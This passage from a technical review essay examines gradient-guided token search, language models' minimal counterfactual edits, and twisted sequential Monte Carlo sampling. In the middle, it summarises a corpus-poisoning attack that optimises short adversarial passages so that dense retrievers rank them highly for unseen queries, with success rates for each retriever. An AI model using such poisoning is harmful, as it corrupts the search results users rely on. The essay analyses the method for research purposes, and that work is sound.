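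The gradient doesn't necessarily cause the variation between runs. Even a search that measured all 600,000 single swaps exactly would stop at a local optimum, and different starting texts would lead to different optima.

### What a shortlist adds

Practical methods have long allowed for the gradient's poor estimates of a swap's effect. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the linear approximation imperfect and therefore measures the true loss for the top 50 tokens at each position. EPO draws its candidates from the top 512 at each position. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* shortlists the top 200 swaps, then measures about 3,200 candidates per step, 64 for each text in its beam.

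In the one-dimensional example, a shortlist of two would contain the tokens at 3 and 2, neither of which lowers the loss. A shortlist of three would add the token at 1, which gives the lowest loss, and a forward pass would identify it.

Even a gradient that predicts poorly can greatly reduce the number of candidates that need testing. Suppose one token in 100 improves the text. Testing 32 random tokens then finds an improvement 28 percent of the time. If a shortlist based on the gradient raises the share of useful tokens to five in 100, testing 32 tokens from it finds an improvement 81 percent of the time. Random testing would need about 163 tokens to match that success rate.

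Another option is to improve the estimate itself. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) averages the gradient over 50 versions of the text, each with one random token changed. The method then swaps tokens at up to 20 positions before computing a new gradient, so an estimate that stays accurate when other words change is probably more useful than one fitted to a single text. Averaging is one of three additions the method makes to the usual procedure, and removing any one of them lowered its success by 5 to 16 percent.

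To find out what the gradient contributes, one has to test candidates from its shortlist against an equal number of other candidates. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this comparison in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They replaced up to 30 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia passages to make the text as surprising as possible to GPT-2. The table shows the average surprise per token in nats.

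| Replacement | Surprise |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| One random token | 8.52 |
| The gradient's first choice | 8.91 |
| The best of the gradient's top 50 | 11.03 |
| The best of the gradient's top 100 | 11.65 |

The gradient's first choice is barely better than a random token, and even that advantage may come from a rule that discards gradient-guided swaps that don't help. Most of the gain appears only when the search measures many candidates. Choosing from a shortlist of 50 also beat using a single random token on three larger versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen models. Chan and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the choice of replacement, but that choice involved both a gradient and up to 50 measurements. They didn't measure 50 random tokens and keep the best, so the gradient's own contribution is unknown. The task also favors random tokens, because they are surprising almost by definition.

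Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) did make this comparison in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. They attacked retrievers, networks that turn search queries and passages into vectors and return the passages closest to a query. They sought a 30-token text that would appear in the top 20 results for as many unseen queries as possible. At each of 2,000 steps, one search tested the 150 tokens that the gradient ranked highest for a randomly chosen position, and the other tested 150 random tokens. The table gives the share of Google queries for which the text reached the top 20.

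| Retriever | Gradient's top 150 | 150 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Contriever, trained further on web searches | 58.4% | 32.5% |
| ANCE | 65.7% | 31.0% |
| DPR, several datasets | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| DPR, one dataset | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The gradient did better every time, by a fraction of a point to 35 points. Both methods took nearly the same amount of computation, since the gradient adds only one backward pass to the 150 measurements. In another of their tests, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match the gradient's top 30. Even if computing the gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, random search needed about 27 times as much in total.

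Su and colleagues also compared the gradient's ranking with the true one. The gradient identified the best token only 9 percent of the time but came within the top ten 58 percent of the time. This makes it very good for shortlisting swaps but poor for choosing one without checking it. The result fits the pattern in ADAPT's experiment, although gradients may work better for retrievers than for SAE latents. The texts were mostly incoherent, so the results don't show whether the gradient helps to find fluent edits.

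Their own method spreads the 150 candidates over the whole text, taking the top five at each of the 30 positions. This raised success on ANCE from 66 to 81 percent. Part of the gain may come from considering more positions at once, since the comparison included no search that spread random tokens the same way.

The evidence that a gradient outperforms a language model's suggestions is weaker. In the translation study, the whole-word search lowered the difficulty network's score from 0.29 to 0.02, while a language model that replaced two words lowered it to 0.18. The gradient thus predicted well how swaps would change the score it was computed from. But the independent measure of translation quality fell equally far in both cases, so the search's additional drop in score didn't make the sentences harder to translate by that measure. The comparison is also uneven, because the language model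 wrote its edit without feedback while the search measured thousands of candidates.

### A test that would settle it

The most direct test is to compare the estimated and true changes in loss for the same swaps. Spearman's rank correlation does this for *n* tokens:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between a token's estimated and true ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. In the one-dimensional example, the estimate ranks the tokens 3, 2, 1, 0.5, while the true order is 1, 0.5, 2, 3. This gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8. For the two nearest tokens alone, ρ is 1.

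Researchers would need to report this correlation separately for near and distant tokens, on several models and for different targets, such as labels, next words and latents. Measuring it would not take long, since a classifier that handles a thousand texts a second could test all 50,000 replacements for one word in under a minute. If the correlation is high for near tokens and falls with distance, GlitchMiner's diagnosis is right. If it is low even for near tokens, restricting the search to near tokens just discards candidates.

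A shortlist's value depends on how many good swaps it contains, which an overall correlation can hide. The same measurements would show how often the gradient's top 512 tokens include a real improvement, compared with 512 random tokens and 512 suggestions from a language model. Running full searches with each type of shortlist for the same computing time, including the time for backward passes, would then show whether better shortlists lead to better texts.

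## Can a language model find the smallest edit that works?

A shortlist of swaps is useful because the search tests them on the target model. A language model that writes an edit in one attempt must estimate how large a change is needed without testing it. Supporters of this approach expect a capable model to estimate this well, especially when it is also the target. Sceptics reply that a model can identify what makes a review negative without being able to predict when an edit is large enough to change its own answer.

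### A test with known nearest edits

Mayne and colleagues tested this with their short descriptions of houses, workers and patients, for which the nearest successful edit is known. In the house-price task, each description gives the floor area (20 possible values) and the number of bedrooms (5 possible values), bathrooms (4) and floors (4), so there are 1,600 possible houses. The model predicts whether each one costs more than $1.5 million. In the other two tasks, it uses age and education to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, and age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The predictions don't have to be correct, because the test depends only on where they change.

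The distance between two descriptions with *p* features is the average change per feature, as a share of that feature's range:

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}.$$

Taking 500 square feet off a house changes its area by 500/9,500 = 0.053 of the range, so the distance is 0.053/4 = 0.013. Removing one bedroom, when houses have up to five, gives a distance of (1/4)/4 = 0.063.

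After answering, each of seven models had to revise the description so that its answer would change. One prompt contained only this instruction, while the other also explained the distance formula and specified the smallest change that worked. In the table, the first number is the share of edits that changed the model's answer, and the second is the average excess distance of those edits.

| Task | Models | Free prompt | Minimal prompt |
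|---|---|---|---|
| Income | average of seven | 97%, 0.13 | 36%, 0.02 |
| Income | o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 50%, 0.02 |
| House prices | average of seven | 96%, 0.36 | 20%, 0.03 |
| House prices | o3 | 100%, 0.42 | 40%, 0.01 |
| Heart disease | average of seven | 98%, 0.36 | 27%, 0.02 |
| Heart disease | o3 | 100%, 0.50 | 32%, 0.02 |

With the free prompt, the models nearly always changed the answer, but their edits were much larger than necessary. An excess of 0.42 is 42 percent of the greatest possible distance. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum value for every other feature.

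With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to succeed. The models found a nearest successful edit for 15 percent of inputs on average, compared with 3 percent under the free prompt, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. About half of the successful minimal edits were as small as possible, but this overstates the models' ability, because small edits succeed mainly when the input is already close to the decision boundary.

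The pattern held under every change that Mayne and colleagues made to the set-up. With Llama 3.3 70B, it appeared under three other distance measures, where asking for the smallest edit cut validity from 100 to about 12 percent. It also appeared with twenty rewordings of each prompt and with random sampling of the answers.

### Why the models miss

One possible cause is that the model's decision boundary moves with small changes in the question's wording, in which case no edit would reliably land just beyond it. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times and found that Llama's answers changed with the wording only in a narrow band of inputs. Of the edits that had failed in the main experiment, 91 percent failed under all 50 wordings.

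Poor arithmetic may also hold back the models that don't reason step by step. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, they were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. But the reasoning models scored 98 percent or more, and o3, which made no mistakes, still failed on 60 percent of the houses when asked for a minimal edit.

The remaining possible explanation is that models fail to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open reasoning model, and in none of them did it try to predict its own answer. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive, as though someone else would judge the result. They then gave it a six-step plan that included proposing an edit, predicting its own answer, adjusting the edit accordingly and considering at least five candidates. Validity on house prices rose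 only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one trace, the model guessed that taking 500 square feet off a house of 10,000 "might be enough to tip the price below the threshold".

This result comes from one model on one task, so it doesn't prove that models can't predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models don't learn to do this in ordinary training because it never rewards them for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation.

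A few queries to the model would supply the missing information. Suppose only the floor area may change, and the model never puts a larger house in a lower price band than a smaller one. Halving the range each time then finds the turning point among 20 areas in at most five queries. The experiment measures how well a language model does without those queries.

### Larger models flip more labels

Kalyvas and colleagues report better results on ordinary text. Ten open models from two families classified film reviews or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then made minimal edits meant to reverse its own answer, and classified the edited text. The table shows the flip rate, then closeness to the original, both averaged over the three ways of prompting.

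| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 4%, 0.70 | 20%, 0.75 |
| Llama 3B | 46%, 0.74 | 23%, 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 90%, 0.77 | 63%, 0.78 |
| Llama 70B | 89%, 0.89 | 89%, 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12%, 0.72 | 51%, 0.73 |
| Qwen 3B | 26%, 0.78 | 64%, 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 74%, 0.66 | 84%, 0.75 |
| Qwen 14B | 80%, 0.80 | 87%, 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 89%, 0.82 | 94%, 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 87%, 0.85 | 94%, 0.77 |

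The rank correlation between model size and flip rate is 0.87, and each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. Closeness to the original depends much less on size, with a correlation of 0.32, so the larger models don't get their extra flips by rewriting more of the text.

These results seem to contradict those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that models mostly failed when asked for minimal edits and saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Three differences between the studies probably explain the discrepancy.

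The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, and only three of the ten models in the table are that large. Those three flip 87 to 89 percent of the reviews, with no sign that more parameters help. Most of the increase in flip rate with size occurs among the smaller models, which are below the range that Mayne and colleagues tested.

The tasks also require different knowledge. Any competent writer knows that changing "dull" to "engaging" makes a review much more positive, but a writer can't work out from the meaning of the words whether a particular model starts classing houses as expensive at 4,000 or 4,500 square feet. The instructions made the house task harder still, because Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit just past the boundary and supplied a formula for measuring it, while Kalyvas and colleagues asked for minimal changes and let the model decide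 what that meant.

Finally, closeness measures how much an edit changes the text, not how much of that change was unnecessary. In a review of 400 words, a closeness of 0.85 means 60 word edits, and nobody knows whether five would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues illustrate their method by changing "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit reverses all three complaints. Perhaps reversing two would have flipped the label, in which case the edit overshoots, as o3 did with its enormous houses.

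Closeness to the original is also hard to compare between models when each one edits text to change its own prediction. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) finds that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how far an input must move before the prediction changes. A model whose decision boundary lies near most texts will therefore seem better at finding small edits than it is.

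The two studies are compatible. Large models are good at changing a text's label when it is clear which words determine it, but the results on free text don't show that they can do this with the smallest edit.

Kalyvas and colleagues found a mild version of the same trade-off when they prompted a model to name the decisive words before editing. This prompt gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 comparisons. Average closeness was 0.80, against 0.75 for the plain prompt and 0.76 when the model edited in the same conversation as its classification. Editing in the same conversation flipped the most labels, 65 percent on average, compared with 63 percent when the model named the words first.

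Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that naming the words reduces flips, but the effect relative to the plain prompt, which averaged 62 percent flips, depends on the model. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89 and flips fell from 94 to 83 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, closeness and flips both rose.

### Trying again after a failure

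Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, take a practical view. If a model can't guess where the boundary is, let it try several times and tell it what went wrong. Their method, iFlip, works on a separate classifier, so the writer doesn't need to know its own boundary:

1. A language model writes a minimal edit aimed at a given label.
2. The target model classifies the edit. If it gives the wanted label, iFlip stops.
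3. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit with feedback and writes a new one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for up to five rounds of revision.

The feedback can take three forms, which need different access to the target model. Confidence feedback gives the target model's probability for its predicted label. Attribution feedback lists the words that most influenced the label. Two of the four attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, can work from outputs alone but need many queries, while the other two need the weights. Verbal feedback is the language model's written criticism of its own edit, and it needs only the target model's label.

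The table gives results with Llama 3.3 70B as the writer and BERT as the target. Each result lists the flip rate, then the average similarity to the original. For the sentence pairs, the methods edited the second sentence.

| Method | Film reviews | News items | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE: one plain prompt | 92.4%, 0.87 | 41.6%, 0.71 | 53.4%, 0.93 |
| CGG: one prompt listing important words | 88.7%, 0.87 | 52.6%, 0.69 | 27.1%, 0.94 |
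| Causal What-Ifs: repeated self-criticism | 92.2%, 0.79 | 63.6%, 0.46 | 42.0%, 0.90 |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6%, 0.88 | 89.0%, 0.47 | 64.2%, 0.84 |
| iFlip, SHAP | 99.6%, 0.88 | 86.0%, 0.48 | 60.6%, 0.83 |
| iFlip, verbal | 99.6%, 0.90 | 90.0%, 0.53 | 68.0%, 0.86 |
| iFlip, all three | 100%, 0.90 | 97.5%, 0.46 | 60.2%, 0.93 |

Across all writers and datasets, iFlip's flip rate was 79 percent higher than that of the three baselines, in relative terms, and its similarity was 5 percent lower. The loss of similarity is much larger on news items, but part of that loss is an artefact, because the averages seem to include failed edits: they stay the same when the same edits are scored against another classifier. FIZLE's edits to news items look restrained partly because more than half of them were too small to flip the label.

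The advantage also depends on the target. Against RoBERTa, when the methods edited the first sentence of each pair, FIZLE flipped 76 percent of the labels with a similarity of 0.91, while the best version of iFlip flipped 73 percent with a similarity of 0.79.

The name of the method gives the feedback more credit than it deserves. Wang and colleagues also ran iFlip with no feedback, so that the writer simply tried again whenever the label hadn't flipped, and with randomly chosen words presented as the important ones. These are the flip rates with OLMo 2 7B, a smaller writer:

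| Method | Film reviews | News items | Pairs, first sentence | Pairs, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| iFlip, random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, SHAP | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| iFlip, confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| iFlip, verbal | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

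Most of the gain over FIZLE remains without any feedback. Random words did better than SHAP's in three of the four columns, so the content of the attributions can't matter much for the flip rate. It seems to matter a little for the size of the edit, since pointing the writer to the most important words instead of the least important ones reduced editing by 11 percent.

Repeated attempts explain only part of iFlip's gain on film reviews. OLMo needed an average of 0.13 rounds of revision per review, so most of its first edits already worked. FIZLE's single edits with the same model worked 58.5 percent of the time, which suggests that iFlip's opening prompt must be better. News items needed about 1.5 rounds and sentence pairs about two, so retrying may have helped more on those tasks.

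Stopping at the first success was essential. When Wang and colleagues made OLMo continue for all five rounds with confidence feedback, its flip rate on news items fell from 78 to 51 percent because later revisions undid edits that had worked. A program could avoid losing these edits by saving each one.

iFlip has no step for making a successful edit smaller. Causal What-Ifs keeps revising after finding a successful edit, in search of a smaller one, but it gets no feedback from the target model on whether the revision still works. MiCE's binary search, which masks less of the text whenever an edit succeeds, is closer to what is needed to find the smallest edit.

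### Training on successes and failures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, study the harder case in which a model edits text to change its own label. They attribute the trade-off to prompting, which doesn't strongly push a model to keep its edits small, so they train the model to do so. The model writes several edits of the same text, and each edit is scored on whether it flips the model's label, how far it moves the raw scores of the labels, and how little of the text it changes. The three parts are added together, and training makes the edit with the highest total more likely and the one with the lowest total less likely.

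Averaged across four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven languages, this gave relative increases over prompting of 12.6 percent in validity and 3.1 percent in similarity. Similarity did not always improve. For Qwen3 8B, validity on one topic-classification dataset rose from 61 to 70 percent, but similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.70. On a dataset of Bible verses, validity rose from 50 to 64 percent and similarity from 0.67 to 0.70.

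The trade-off reappeared when part of the score was removed. Removing the term for small edits raised validity but made the edits much larger, while removing the term for flips lowered validity by about 12 points and made the edits smaller. A model can evidently learn a better compromise than it finds by default, but 15 to 40 percent of the trained models' edits still failed, depending on the model and dataset.

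### Self-prediction in newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old. More recent work has re-examined whether models can predict their own behaviour, but not whether they can find the smallest edit.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which has the same first author, tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. These questions come from real datasets and differ from the original in only a few features. The paper finds that the explanations do help, but an explanation can be right that floor area matters without specifying how many square feet would change the answer.

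Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict the effect of specific edits. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one of 30. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, and trained two Qwen models on questions about themselves. Both improved substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was given only the conversation.

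The improvement didn't seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. If that holds more widely, a model has no special advantage in editing text to cross its own decision boundary.

These questions were also easier than finding a minimal edit. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. The questions excluded edits with shifts in between, which are the ones that land close to the boundary.

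*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an "overwhelming failure" of models to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances. Its remedy, like iFlip, replaces the guess with a query, in which the model sends the altered question to a fresh copy of itself and reads the answer.

### Bounding the nearest edit in ordinary prose

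It is not yet known whether a current model, without feedback, can edit free text so that it only just crosses the decision boundary. Testing this requires a rough idea of the smallest edit that would work. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for long texts, but it is possible to set limits on it.

For a short text, checking every single-word edit can set a lower limit on the number of changes needed. The twelve-word film review allows 600,000 swaps, 12 deletions and 13 × 50,000 = 650,000 insertions, or about 1.25 million single-word edits. A classifier that handles a thousand texts a second would check them in 21 minutes. A language model that handles ten a second would need about 35 hours, which is feasible for a few dozen reviews. If none of these edits flips the label, the nearest successful edit has at least two changes, and a model that succeeds with two has found the minimum.

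Undoing parts of an edit that worked gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit that works, for texts of any length. The rewritten sentence about the dull, predictable movie differs from the original by seven word edits, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways of keeping some and reversing the rest. Testing all of them on the target model would show whether fewer of these edits would also have flipped the label. Some of the combinations will be ungrammatical, so the test should record both the smallest one that flips the label and the smallest that also reads naturally.

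The same models should write edits under both a free and a minimal prompt, and the results should count failures as well as successes. Each model should edit for another model's boundary as well as its own. If it does equally well on both, as the results of Karvonen and colleagues suggest it will, then it needs better information about the target model, even when the target is itself.

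## Why fluency and effect are hard to reach together

Methods that combine gradients with a language model still tend to gain effect by losing fluency, or the reverse. The output of an ideal combination is easy to write as a formula, but the formula also shows why nobody can compute that output directly.

### The ideal distribution

Suppose an editor drew each possible text *x′* at random with probability

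$$\pi(x') = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(x')\; e^{\text{effect}(x')/T}\; e^{-d(x,x')/s}.$$

Here *p* is the text's probability under a language model, the effect is the score or activation to raise, and *d* is the distance to the original. The temperature *T* sets how much the effect counts, and *s* sets how far the text may move from the original. Raising the effect by 1 makes a text 2.7 times as likely to be drawn when *T* = 1, and 7.4 times as likely when *T* = 0.5. A text with a low value for any factor is rarely drawn, so a typical draw would do reasonably well on all three criteria.

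Taking logarithms and multiplying by *T* recovers the familiar sum of penalties. For a text of *n* tokens with cross-entropy *C*,

$$T \ln \pi(x') = \text{effect}(x') - nT\,C(x') - \frac{T}{s}\,d(x,x') + \text{constant}.$$

The fluency weight λ in a method such as EPO therefore corresponds to *nT*.

The obstacle is *Z*, the sum of the three factors' product over every possible text. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, but for texts of twelve tokens the sum has about 2 × 10⁵⁶ terms. An ordinary language model never needs such a sum because, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) explains, its probabilities add up to 1 at each token and therefore over whole texts.

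Some sampling methods avoid computing *Z*. MHA, the sampler by Zhang and colleagues, compares two texts at a time, so *Z* cancels out, but it changes only one word per step. Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the language model and keeps each with a probability proportional to the remaining factors. This gives exact samples but discards nearly everything when the wanted texts are rare.

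Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) measured how much text rejection sampling discards in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. A small model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and the effect was the logarithm of the probability that a classifier assigned to the label "toxic content", which the stories rarely received. At *T* = 1, rejection sampling kept 0.99 percent of the stories, and their average probability for the label was 0.38. Lowering *T* to 0.1 raised the average to 0.91, but only 0.06 percent of the stories were kept. Fluency and effect therefore already conflict in the distribution, before any search algorithm introduces its own errors.

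Rejection sampling is infeasible when the text must stay close to an original. A 12-token text with a cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token, the average for such slices of the Pile, has a probability of e^(−44.4), or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A model sampling without constraints would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts to produce it. Most texts that differ from it by at most three words are ungrammatical and even less likely.

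### What left-to-right writing lacks

A language model could sample from the ideal distribution one token at a time if it had one more piece of information. Let *S* be the event that the finished text succeeds, for instance by getting the wanted label. By Bayes' rule, the right probability for the next token *z_t* is

$$p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, S) = p(z_t \mid z_{<t}) \times \frac{P(S \mid z_{<t}, z_t)}{P(S \mid z_{<t})}.$$

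This is the token's ordinary probability times the factor by which the token changes the chance of success. Suppose a model has written "The film is", the wanted label is positive, and only two words can follow.

| Next word | Ordinary probability | Chance of success after it | Product | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 82% |
| dull | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 18% |

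The products add up to 0.098, the chance of success before the word is chosen. Dividing each product by 0.098 gives the last column. "Dull" still has a sizable share because the model generates it so often, and a review that starts that way occasionally turns positive.

For the full ideal distribution, the chance of success is replaced by the look-ahead term, which is the average of e^(effect/T) · e^(−d/s) over all possible endings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sampler with the true look-ahead term draws from exactly the right distribution. The sampler does not have to compute *Z*, because at each step it only has to make the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1.

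The look-ahead term also contains a sum. With six tokens still to write, it averages over 50,000⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸, possible endings.

Scoring an unfinished text is no substitute for scoring the finished one. A sentiment classifier would probably label "I expected to hate this film, but" negative, although most endings would make it positive. Gradients don't solve this problem either, because the loss is computed on a finished text. The gradient indicates how to change words that are already there, but a model writing from left to right has to choose each word before the rest of the text exists.

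One remedy is to write a few possible endings and average their scores. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two endings at a time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, three models with 7 billion parameters each solved 63 to 79 percent when the sampler scored only what they had written so far, and 78 to 88 percent with the full method. The full method also rewrote weak partial solutions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to scoring possible endings.

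Two endings would be of little use for the film review. After "dull", both would fail 96 percent of the time, and the estimated chance of success would then be zero. For just one word at one position, it would take an average of 50 endings to see one success.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate the look-ahead term instead. They call the estimate a twist, written ψ, and use it to manage a population of partial texts:

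1. Start with *K* copies of the prompt.
2. Have the language model add one token to each.
3. Give each partial text a weight of ψ after the token divided by ψ before it.
4. Draw *K* texts from the population in proportion to these weights. The same text may be drawn several times.
5. Repeat until the texts are complete. For the last weight, use the target model's real score in place of the twist's estimate.

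If ten partial texts all read "The film is", on average one continues with "great" and nine with "dull". With an accurate twist, the "great" text gets a weight of 0.8/0.098 = 8.16 and each "dull" text gets 0.02/0.098 = 0.20. Redrawing ten texts according to these weights gives about eight with "great" and two with "dull", which matches the 82 percent in the table. Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring texts, so it would not reproduce these proportions.

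A poor twist wastes computation, but because step 5 uses the real score, the output still approaches the ideal distribution as the number of partial texts grows.

To train the twist, Zhao and colleagues raise ψ on the beginnings of successful texts and lower it on the beginnings that the current twist already favours. When they have no successful texts, they use the sampler's output, weighted by the real score. A trained twist can also adjust the next-token probabilities in step 2, before the model draws. In a test where successful texts were so rare that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws, this adjustment gave nearly exact samples with far fewer partial texts than redrawing alone.

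The quality of the result depended on the task. Zhao and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution to the sampler's, which is 0 when the two are identical. For one-star product reviews beginning "I bought this", the divergence was 0.47 nats, the lowest of six methods. For infilling, where the model had to write 15 tokens that led naturally into ten given ones, it was 8.87 nats, and training the writing model directly on successful examples did better, at 4.90.

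Of the two tasks, infilling is closer to editing because the text on the right is already fixed. The comparison is confounded, though, because the tasks used different language models and a single twist had to work for 2,000 different continuations in the infilling test.

### What it costs to look ahead

Training a twist requires successful examples, which are rarest where the twist would help most. In the story experiment by Kim and colleagues, a small twist network learned poorly when only one story in 1,700 qualified. They therefore retrained the language model on the sampler's output, trained a new twist for it and repeated the cycle, correcting the weights to keep the goal the same. The divergence from the ideal distribution fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first cycle and to 7.02 in the second, so most of the gap remained.

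A larger network might learn a better twist, but the sampler has to run it for every partial text at every token. Adjusting all 50,000 next-token probabilities would be slower still if each needed its own evaluation. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate evaluations by using a simpler statistical model of the endings, which scores every candidate token in one operation. This method adds 14 percent to generation time.

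Redrawing also reduces variety. In the example, the eight texts with "great" are copies of one ancestor. If the twist scored that ancestor too high, most of the population consists of copies of a poor candidate.

Small errors can build up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues imagine a model that writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, where a text succeeds if it contains no *c*. A correct sampler writes *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the learned look-ahead term is 10 percent too high after every *a*. The sampler then writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent. Nobody would notice this over 12 letters, but over 10,000 the sampler produces about 5,240 *a*'s instead of the expected 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many. The error is minor for a short edit but may matter for a rewritten article.

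One remedy is to let the sampler erase tokens as well as add them, because an estimate that comes too late to guide the choice of a token may still show that the token was a mistake. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tested erasing tokens at points where a language model was about to make an error. Continuing normally gave a correct text 33 percent of the time. Erasing one token first raised this to 37 percent, and erasing eight raised it to 79 percent.

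A bad look-ahead term, or twist, can be worse than none. In *LatticeSMC*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2026) generated dances in four chunks and rewarded repetition of earlier movements, which can't be measured before the third chunk. Drawing from 32 complete dances according to their rewards gave an average reward of 0.90. A sampler with a learned twist averaged 0.87, while one that used the measured rewards without a learned twist averaged 0.92.

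The estimates may improve if the network also receives other attempts at the same task and their scores. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that this makes a network's estimates for partial texts much more accurate. An editing method could easily supply these attempts, since it already produces and scores many.

Editing adds a difficulty absent from these experiments, because the distance term depends on the original text and the look-ahead term therefore differs for each review. A twist would need the original as an additional input, much as the infilling twist received the given continuation.

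### The two-token trap

Gradient-guided searches such as EPO work on complete texts, so they don't need a look-ahead term. Their difficulty is that they change one token at a time.

Suppose a neuron responds to "Los Angeles" and the text contains "New York". The table gives invented effects and cross-entropies, and the resulting scores for two values of λ.

| Text | Effect | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0 |
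|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Los York | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| New Angeles | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Los Angeles | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

With λ = 1, changing both words raises the score by 4.5, but changing only one lowers it by 3. A search that keeps its best candidates will therefore rank almost any harmless swap elsewhere in the text above either single change. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty, but then "Los York" scores the same as thousands of other swaps that have no effect.

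The linear estimate adds up the separate effects of the two swaps, so it predicts 0 + 0 = 0 for the pair. The actual effect is 5, all of it from combining the swaps. A better gradient wouldn't help, because both zeros are already correct.

MHA can cross the gap because it sometimes accepts a worse text. If the score at λ = 1 were the logarithm of a text's weight, MHA would accept "Los York" with probability e⁻³, or about 5 percent. But it would first have to propose that swap, and then propose "Angeles" before it went back to "New York".

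Testing every pair of swaps takes too long, even if limited to adjacent words. If a language model narrowed each position to 100 plausible tokens, a twelve-token text would have 11 × 100² = 110,000 adjacent pairs to test, which would take less than two minutes at a thousand texts a second. This works only if "Los" is among the 100 tokens for its position, and nothing in particular would make the language model rank it that high.

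Thompson and colleagues describe the same trap in EPO, especially when an important word consists of two tokens. They suggest allowing insertions and deletions. The trap may partly explain why their 60 runs on the "for example" neuron ended at such different activations.

Another of their experiments helps to distinguish a failed search from a real shortage of fluent, effective texts. They chose 350 random directions in the activations of Pythia-12B and searched for the 12-token texts that best matched each one. EPO found closer matches than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. But when they counted only the EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6 nats, the scan's matches were slightly closer. EPO therefore seems to have missed readable texts that matched at least as well as those it found. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they didn't apply the cross-entropy limit to the scanned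 texts, some of which may also have been odd.

### Targets that give no partial credit

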